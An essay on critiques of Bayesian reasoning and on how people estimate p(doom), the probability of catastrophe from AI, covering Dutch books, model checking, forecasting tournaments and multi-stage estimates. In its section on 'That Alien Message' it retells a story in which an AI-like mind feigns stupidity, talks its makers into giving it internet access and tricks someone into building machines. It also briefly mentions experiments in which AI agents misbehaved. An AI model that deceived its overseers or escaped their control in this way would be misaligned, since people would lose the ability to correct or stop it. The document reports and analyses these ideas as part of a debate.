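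Dutch book arguments use bets to show that credences should be coherent. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a treatment works and 50% confident that it doesn't. She pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it works, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever happens. Only coherent credences avoid such a guaranteed loss. The argument assumes that she will buy or sell any bet at the price that matches her credence, but real people can refuse, or offer 50 cents for a ticket they would sell only for 70. Coherent credences can also be badly wrong. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a harmless drug is poison, and 0.1% sure that it's safe, can't lose to a Dutch book.

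Complete class theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compare statistical methods by their average error under each possible state of the world. Under certain technical conditions, if no other method does at least as well in every state and better in some, the method is either Bayesian for some prior or a limiting case of Bayesian methods. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, which was on LessWrong by September 2025, calls this result by far the best argument a Bayesian has. But the prior need not represent what anybody knows. Ignoring the data and always estimating a cure rate of 70% also meets the theorems' standard, because no other method does as well when the true rate is 70%.

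The post's main complaint is that coherence guarantees neither of the two things people most want from a reasoner. One is that her beliefs approach the truth as data accumulate. When only a few quantities are unknown, a Bayesian's beliefs will do so if her prior doesn't rule out the truth, though this may take a lot of data. If the cure rate is 70% and she starts at a million to one in favour of 60%, she will need about 640 patients to reach even odds. In problems with infinitely many unknowns, such as estimating a curve that could have any shape, the statisticians David Freedman and Persi Diaconis found priors that never lead to the truth. Joseph Doob proved that convergence can fail only in cases to which the prior gives zero probability, but in these problems those cases can include many possibilities.

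The other is calibration. A coherent forecaster is always sure that her own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, however bad they are. In the post's example, a programmer tests a method for estimating the strength of gravity on simulated data, and its 95% intervals contain the true value about 1% of the time. Any engineer would take this for a bug, yet the intervals might follow correctly from a bad prior. Some frequentist methods guarantee calibration with any amount of data, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

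The best reply in the comments is that calibration and similar properties are only proxies for what people want, and that a method designed to maximise one will tend to do badly in some other way. In the screening problem, for example, a doctor who ignores every mammogram and gives each woman a 1% chance of cancer is perfectly calibrated but useless. The same commenter adds that frequentism allows almost any method, while Bayes allows far fewer. That is a good reason to try Bayesian methods first, but it doesn't show that other methods work only by approximating them.

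Ordinary regression, one of Yudkowsky's own examples, is an awkward case for that claim. The post points out that no genuine prior produces it exactly, because the prior would have to treat every slope as equally probable, and such a prior can't add up to 1. The commenter answers that a very wide prior gives practically the same line. That is true, but then the Bayesian calculation is approximating regression, not the other way round. vae quotes a similar warning from the statistician Andrew Gelman about lasso, a form of regularised regression. Lasso gives the single most probable answer under a certain prior, but with many coefficients that answer is often a poor summary of the posterior. Gelman concludes that having a matching prior doesn't make lasso a Bayesian method.

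### Checking the model

Gelman is a leading Bayesian statistician who rejects the usual philosophy of Bayesian statistics. He and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician critical of Bayesianism, set out their alternative in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They hold that researchers must check a model against the data as a separate step from Bayesian updating. Updating redistributes credence among the models on a list, and the total is always 1, so some model will rank highest even if they are all bad.

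Suppose that 48 of the 70 cures came among the first 50 patients and only 22 among the last 50. The likelihood ratio between 70% and 60% is still 8.7, because it depends only on the totals. But if every patient had the same chance of a cure, whatever that chance was, fewer than one in a hundred million trials with 70 cures would have 48 or more of them in the first half. Something changed partway through, perhaps the batch of the drug. On Gelman's approach, a statistician would simulate data from the fitted model, see that they don't resemble the real data, and expand the model.

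In *Popper and Jaynes* (2013), Gelman says that an example in Jaynes's book influenced him. In it, Jaynes sets up a model of a die, presents data that contradict it and then expands the model. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) also traces Gelman's view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by trying to refute its own theories. Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist testing, objected that a failed check doesn't show which repair is correct, since many would fit the data. Gelman replied that he uses checks to find problems in a model he already wants to use, and that he often isn't sure what to do next.

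A strict Bayesian could say that a change of batch should have been on the list from the start, with a small prior. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who had listed every possibility would need no separate check, but real researchers have short lists and often learn that something is missing only when a check fails.

### Pop Bayesianism and the case against credences

David Chapman, a writer who trained in artificial intelligence, thinks the popular version of the doctrine has little to do with the theorem. In a passage quoted in *What Bayesianism taught me*, he reduces "pop Bayesianism" to "don't be so sure of your beliefs" and being less sure when contrary evidence turns up. He calls this advice common sense and wonders whether the movement's leaders use the formula to intimidate people into accepting it.

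Scott Alexander replied in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* that this kind of sense is less common than Chapman thinks. Some people believe only what they can prove, and others decide that since nothing is certain they should believe nothing. As a medical student, Alexander discussed a patient whose remarks had sounded faintly suicidal. Another student wanted to commit the man to hospital unless everyone was totally certain he was safe. Alexander pointed out that there was "some chance" the student would shoot himself too.

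The story shows an intelligent person handling uncertainty badly, but it supports believing things to a degree, which one can do without treating Bayes' theorem as a law. Chapman makes much the same point in the comments. He thinks Bayesianism is "extremely limited" as an account of good thinking, though not wrong. When he says so, people reply that Bayesianism really means being rational and paying attention to evidence, which leaves the word with almost no meaning. He compares this to Cortez planting the flag for Spain.

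Vaden Masrani, who works on Bayesian methods in machine learning, accepts Bayesian statistics but rejects credences. In *The Credence Assumption* he attacks the assumption in Cox's theorem that every belief has a number. He argues that no law of nature requires this assumption and that the supposed laws of rationality don't apply to anyone who doesn't make it, whereas nobody can exceed the speed of light by changing their assumptions.

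Masrani is right about Cox's theorem, but he wrongly treats Dutch book arguments as depending on it. They start from the prices at which people will bet, and anyone who buys insurance has to accept some price. People without exact credences can avoid a sure loss by leaving a gap between their buying and selling prices, but only if at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside the gaps. Masrani can therefore reject exact numbers without being able to reject the rules of probability entirely.

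Masrani takes his alternative from Popper. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* he recommends inventing options, criticising them as thoroughly as possible and choosing the one that survives. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time, taking leave or changing whatever was wrong with the job. This is better advice than to calculate the expected values of quitting and staying, and Bayes' theorem would not have supplied the extra options.

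It is hard to criticise ideas without relying on probabilities, however. Alexander imagined a president who learns that an alien spacecraft is about to land and puts the military on alert, but not the banana plantations. He argued that this choice implies a judgement about what the aliens probably want. Masrani answered that the president rejects the banana plan because it won't accomplish anything, but that reason also depends on a judgement that the aliens probably haven't come for bananas.

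Masrani's stronger objection is to probabilities that no data constrain, including some forecasts about AI, because any expert can put forward a rival number and nobody learns anything from the exchange. His correspondent brought up the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments. Masrani replied that they succeed by correcting their errors, and that one of the best, Tim Minto, made hundreds of revised forecasts without once using Bayes' theorem. The forecasters' record still counts somewhat against him, because they gave personal probabilities for events without close precedent, with measurable accuracy. But those questions had answers within months, so the record is much weaker support for probabilities for events decades away.

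### Revisions from inside

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and a critic from within Yudkowsky's own circle, objected in *Against strong bayesianism* to treating Bayesianism as an ideal by which to understand real minds. In 2024 he divided the doctrine into five claims about ideal reasoning:

1. It deals in statements that are either true or false.
2. Each statement gets a credence.
3. Credences are personal degrees of belief.
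4. At any moment, they obey the rules of probability.
5. New evidence changes them by Bayes' theorem.

Masrani rejects credences altogether. Frequentists, as Ngo describes them, keep probabilities but tie them to long-run frequencies instead of personal belief. Rationalists have also worked on two smaller revisions.

Garrabrant induction drops the requirement that credences be coherent at every moment. The rules of probability assign every mathematical theorem a probability of 1, so a coherent reasoner would already have to know every theorem. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a substitute that works like a market. Traders buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and the prices serve as credences. The prices may be inconsistent at any given time, but no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably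 quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. This weaker protection against Dutch books makes the prices coherent in the long run. The method is far too slow to use, but it covers mathematical discovery, which Yudkowsky left out of his argument from thermodynamics.

Radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, keeps credences coherent but lets them change without Bayes' theorem. The theorem requires someone to learn a definite fact. Suppose instead that a doctor squints at a smudged mammogram report and becomes 70% confident that it says "positive". Jeffrey's rule averages the two possible posteriors:

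0.7 × 7.8% + 0.3 × 0.22% ≈ 5.5%

A strict Bayesian would update on the exact pattern of ink, but nobody could say how probable that pattern was under each hypothesis. In the version Ngo describes, reasoners may also change their credences just by thinking for longer, as long as those credences eventually settle.

Ngo himself objects to dividing statements into true and false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that there are no mountains. He thinks people should reason with whole models, which can be closer to the truth or further from it, and that scientists spend most of their effort building them. His example is quantum gravity. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities, so he argues that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. The example isn't decisive, because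 physicists have hardly any experiments that bear on quantum gravity, and a Bayesian can blame that lack of evidence instead of a lack of models.

One LessWrong reader replied that models fit easily into a Bayesian framework. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, it is more useful to ask how many metres off that might be than how true it is. A Bayesian can be almost certain that every point on the Earth's surface is within 1% of the same distance from the centre. When a speaker's meaning is unclear, the Bayesian can assign probabilities to the possible meanings. Ngo answered that vagueness isn't uncertainty. Someone who gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 80% because the word "sphere" is vague should also give at least 80% to the claim that the Earth has no mountains.

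The reply works whenever someone can replace the vague statement with a precise one, as with the 1% margin. But someone has to find the precise statement first, and the reader agreed that Bayesianism offers little or no help with that. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes had compared faulting Bayesian methods for not creating hypotheses to criticising a computer because it won't push its own button. He also called conceiving the right hypothesis the highest form of creativity.

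## Bayesian reasoning about AI risk and p(doom), 2008 to 2026

### Physics from a falling apple

In May 2008 Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story that applied his ideal of Bayesian reasoning to artificial intelligence. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and over a month and a half they send about 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later. From the first picture, some physicists guess that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. By the third, they have a good theory of how the objects move. The senders are dim, slow creatures who are apparently running Earth as a simulation. The humans play stupid, talk the creatures into giving them internet access, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that grow into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for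 the humans and three days for the creatures.

The humans stand for an AI and the creatures for the people who built it. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. The main limit he accepts comes from probability theory, which says that nobody can expect one bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If he is right, an AI's makers could not keep it ignorant by giving it very little data, and they might not notice how much it had worked out.

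The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but nobody could learn this from a webcam. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze would move them much further. The video fits many other theories equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun to show that Einstein's theory was better than Newton's. More frames of the same apple would soon provide no new information. titotal adds that the apple and grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, made with code that contains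 neither theory of gravity.

One commenter replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory. Its equations are hard to solve but short to write down, which should make it more probable under a prior based on simplicity. That would keep general relativity on the list, which is all that Yudkowsky claimed. But a reasoner with a Solomonoff prior has every computable theory on its list before it sees any frames. To act on a theory, it needs to give that theory much more credence than its rivals, and seeing the frames doesn't change the odds between theories that predict the same frames.

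The objection refutes the webcam example but not the warning about AI. In the story, the humans escape only after reading the creatures' physics papers and learning from their experiments. titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more information than two pictures.

### Where the numbers come from

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a LessWrong comment in 2009. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several prominent researchers began to warn about AI. In a survey of AI researchers that year, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Individual estimates of p(doom) range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to at least 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Yudkowsky's is above 95%. Some people count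 only extinction as doom, while others include a future in which people live comfortably but no longer control anything.

Many people simply state a hunch. Those who calculate usually break the catastrophe into steps and multiply. The best-known example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out six premises about events before 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

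- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skills (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that stay within their designers' intentions are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use (40%).
- Some flawed systems seek power in highly damaging ways (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
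- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

Yudkowsky had already attacked this kind of calculation as the "multiple-stage fallacy". One example was a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. In a passage quoted by Max Harms, a researcher at his institute, Yudkowsky argues that people don't raise the later probabilities enough after supposing that the earlier stages have happened, and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome. He adds that they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

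The first fault can make a large difference. Five stages at 50% each multiply to about 3%. But if passing the first stage would show that the situation is worse than it seemed, so that each later stage should get 80%, the result is about 20%.

Harms was replying to a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and answered that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the ones before it. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. Harms showed how easily the same method can produce a high number. If humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of survival feels about right for any one year, the chance of doom over the century is 63%.

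The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the fault is in the numbers put into it. A useful check is to list the steps that would lead to a good outcome, multiply their probabilities too, and see whether the two results add up to 100%.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published the working behind his p(doom) in unusual detail. He started from a list compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. It contains 11 reasons not to expect doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" or "Intelligence yields moral goodness". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or outperform people at nearly all mental work.) Robins gave most of these claims a probability and combined the results in a flowchart rather than multiplying them all, because some claims matter only on certain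 branches. For instance, whether controlling superintelligent AI would bring peace matters only if someone works out how to control it. In the episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira warned that the claims aren't independent and that multiplying them is "fraught with peril".

In June 2025 the flowchart gave 30.6%. Robins then read about experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents misbehaved, and lowered his credence that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25%. This probably explains why the total rose to about 37.5%.

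That seemed far too high to him, so he lowered it with three "Bayes factors" (likelihood ratios). He chose 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. The three factors multiply to 0.09, which reduced his estimate from 37.5% to 3.38%.

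Robins multiplied the probability by the likelihood ratio, but under Bayes' theorem the ratio multiplies the odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 3 to 5. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.27 to 5, or a probability of 5.1%. Robins's three factors justified cutting the odds about 11-fold, but he cut them about 17-fold.

During the debate with Shapira he changed some of his figures and ended at 8%. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called the whole adjustment a mistake. He dropped the factor for failed predictions, partly because most people who had predicted doom in the past knew little science, and partly because nobody can look back on a human extinction. He dropped the factor for insiders because many of them had since raised the alarm. For example, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US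 government to help pace AI development.

He kept the superforecasters, but now averaged their estimate with his own. His flowchart had risen to 42.22%. The median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. With a 60% weight on the superforecasters, the result is:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Most of the change came from the method. Applying the new average to the old 37.5% would have given 15.5%, while applying the old factors to the new 42.22% would have given only 3.8%. The year's evidence was mixed. He cut his credence that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5% because of rapid progress. But he became more hopeful that people would catch and stop a dangerous AI, raising that figure from 20% to 30%, because a series of alarming but limited incidents had made companies and governments pay attention.

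Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary, and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. He also writes that "Bayes' theorem alone is underspecified in cases like this". To apply the theorem, he would have to know how much more often superforecasters say 0.88% when no catastrophe is coming than when one is, and no one has a record from which to estimate that.

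### Does sharing evidence bring agreement?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal Bayesians with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. Suppose two of them see different evidence and then announce their posteriors. If those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, they must be equal. The two don't have to share their evidence, because each can infer something about what the other has seen from the other's posterior.

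People discussing AI don't behave like this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over several months they competed for prize money, making forecasts alone, discussing them in teams and reading other teams' arguments. The two groups barely moved towards each other. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

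The wording of such questions can affect the answers more than the debate does. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers discuss a millionfold difference between the public's answers in percentages and in odds. One points out that even a much smaller effect among superforecasters would greatly change their estimates.

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, questioning experts and looking for the source of their disagreement. Before they began, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. Afterwards the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210.

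The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would transform the world and what counts as a catastrophe. The Institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so 0.12% isn't a typical superforecaster's answer, though Robins used it as one in 2025.

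None of this contradicts Aumann's theorem, which assumes a common prior that the participants had no reason to share. The theorem also assumes that each person trusts the other to reason perfectly, which nobody in these debates does. Telling people to share their evidence and update is therefore not enough to resolve their disagreement.

The results of the tournament's short-term questions have not settled the matter either. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the questions that had come due and their fears about the long run.

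In the survey that Robins used, which the Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster also put the chance of the same catastrophe at 0.1% by 2030 and 2.4% by 2100. These figures were higher than in earlier rounds. But superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had already given 2.1% for 2100, so four years of rapid progress in AI seem to have changed the typical answer very little.

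### Whether the number means anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement. No past event is similar enough to supply a frequency, as past accidents do for insurers, and there is no theory of AI and society comparable to the laws of motion that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, they argue, because track records are almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. Under the Brier score, someone who gives a 1% chance to disasters whose real chance is one in a million loses only 0.0001 points on each one that doesn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of these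 estimates.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar comparison with COVID. It argues that researchers could build COVID models from data on hospital cases and test them against actual deaths, whereas no model leads from today's experiments on AI to a "15% chance of extinction".

Scott Alexander defended such numbers in a 2024 essay on non-frequentist probabilities. He argued that a probability doesn't have to reflect how much its author knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and it is also 50% for a biased coin if you don't know which side it favours. People who refuse to give numbers still say "unlikely" or "a real risk", which are vaguer versions of the same judgement. And some forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities for one-off events without any formal model.

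Alexander is right that a government can't avoid making a judgement, because ignoring the risk means acting as though the probability were low. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records still holds, because it is about whether to trust a particular number. A government could reasonably treat 5% and 20% as much the same and look for policies that make sense under both.

A 2026 LessWrong essay raises a different objection from within Bayesianism. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable people with different theories would reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, even for an asteroid unlike any that has hit the Earth, because observations of its orbit will overwhelm anyone's prior. The author argues that p(doom) is not canonical, because a theory that predicts doom and one that predicts safety can both fit everything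 seen so far. The posterior is then little more than the prior, as with the many-worlds and collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics. Some news even moves people's estimates in opposite directions. Robins found the recent incidents reassuring in one respect, since people responded to them, but someone else could take them as proof that AI companies have lost control.

A commenter replied that the everyday world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics that an ideal reasoner could use to settle the question. The author answered that even a large amount of evidence is useless unless the rival theories predict it differently. This is correct, but the essay assumes, without showing, that the theories make the same predictions. Robins lowered his credence that AI would be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15% because of Anthropic's experiments, so he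 at least thought that the theories predicted different results.

The essay also argues that nobody can define "permanent loss of humanity's potential" precisely enough to check, since humanity might still recover later. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking about deaths before a fixed date.

Another possibility is to report more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Only one face in six is certain to have a star, so what Lohn calls Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four faces can have one, because two are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among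 the visible faces.

Lohn proposes that AI experts give three figures that add up to 1: how far the evidence supports catastrophe, how far it supports safety, and how much remains unknown. A minister told that p(doom) is 25% should want to know the three figures behind it. They could be 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from an adviser who thinks the evidence is complete, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from one who knows almost nothing but finds the little evidence there is three to one in favour of safety.

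However, the minister can't tell from the three figures what to do. Lohn's figures for the die are like offering 17 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on a star and refusing to sell one for less than 67 cents. This avoids a Dutch book, but it doesn't settle whether to buy or sell at 40 cents. A government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure may well be in that position.

### Worried people who dislike p(doom)

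Some of the strongest objections to quoting p(doom) come from people who think the danger from AI is grave. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), called the term a shibboleth that outsiders find easy to mock. Yudkowsky, who many people assume invented the term, has asked people to stop using it. In an X thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that after he spent two decades telling people not to exchange made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, they started exchanging p(doom) estimates instead.

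He gives five reasons. A useful number would depend on what people do about AI. Two people with the same number may have completely different models of the world. Forcing a rough intuition into a figure may "do violence to your own mind", and he avoids doing it himself. Most people have never trained in calibration. And people use the number socially, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction.

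Yudkowsky taught that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, but he had always distinguished laws from tools. One can believe that a law governs good reasoning without thinking that people reason better when they state probabilities as numbers. Another LessWrong user told him that p(doom) was a predictable result of his own 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which measured humanity's chances in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about *changing* the odds and never gave an absolute figure.

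His alternative has problems too. Commenters pointed out that any policy only reduces the risk, so the question needs a threshold, and that several partial measures might work better than a single sufficient one. One researcher who works on preventing an AI takeover said it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate, although the most useful probabilities are conditional on a particular plan.

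Harms, who also detests the term, thinks people should discuss ideas instead of checking whether someone has the right posterior. Likelihood ratios are more informative than posteriors for this purpose. A pessimist whose credence in doom falls from 99% to 90% still sounds desperate, but the odds of doom have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1. That person has therefore seen evidence that favours survival by 11:1, and others can examine that evidence whatever their priors.

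Defenders of p(doom) claim less for it than its critics suppose. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends it mainly as a quick way to find out what to talk about. Someone at an AI company who answers less than 1% probably doesn't know the arguments, while someone who answers 80% needs to discuss what to do. Shapira thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of useful information, but an important one. When he hosted a debate on his show between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, he found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%.
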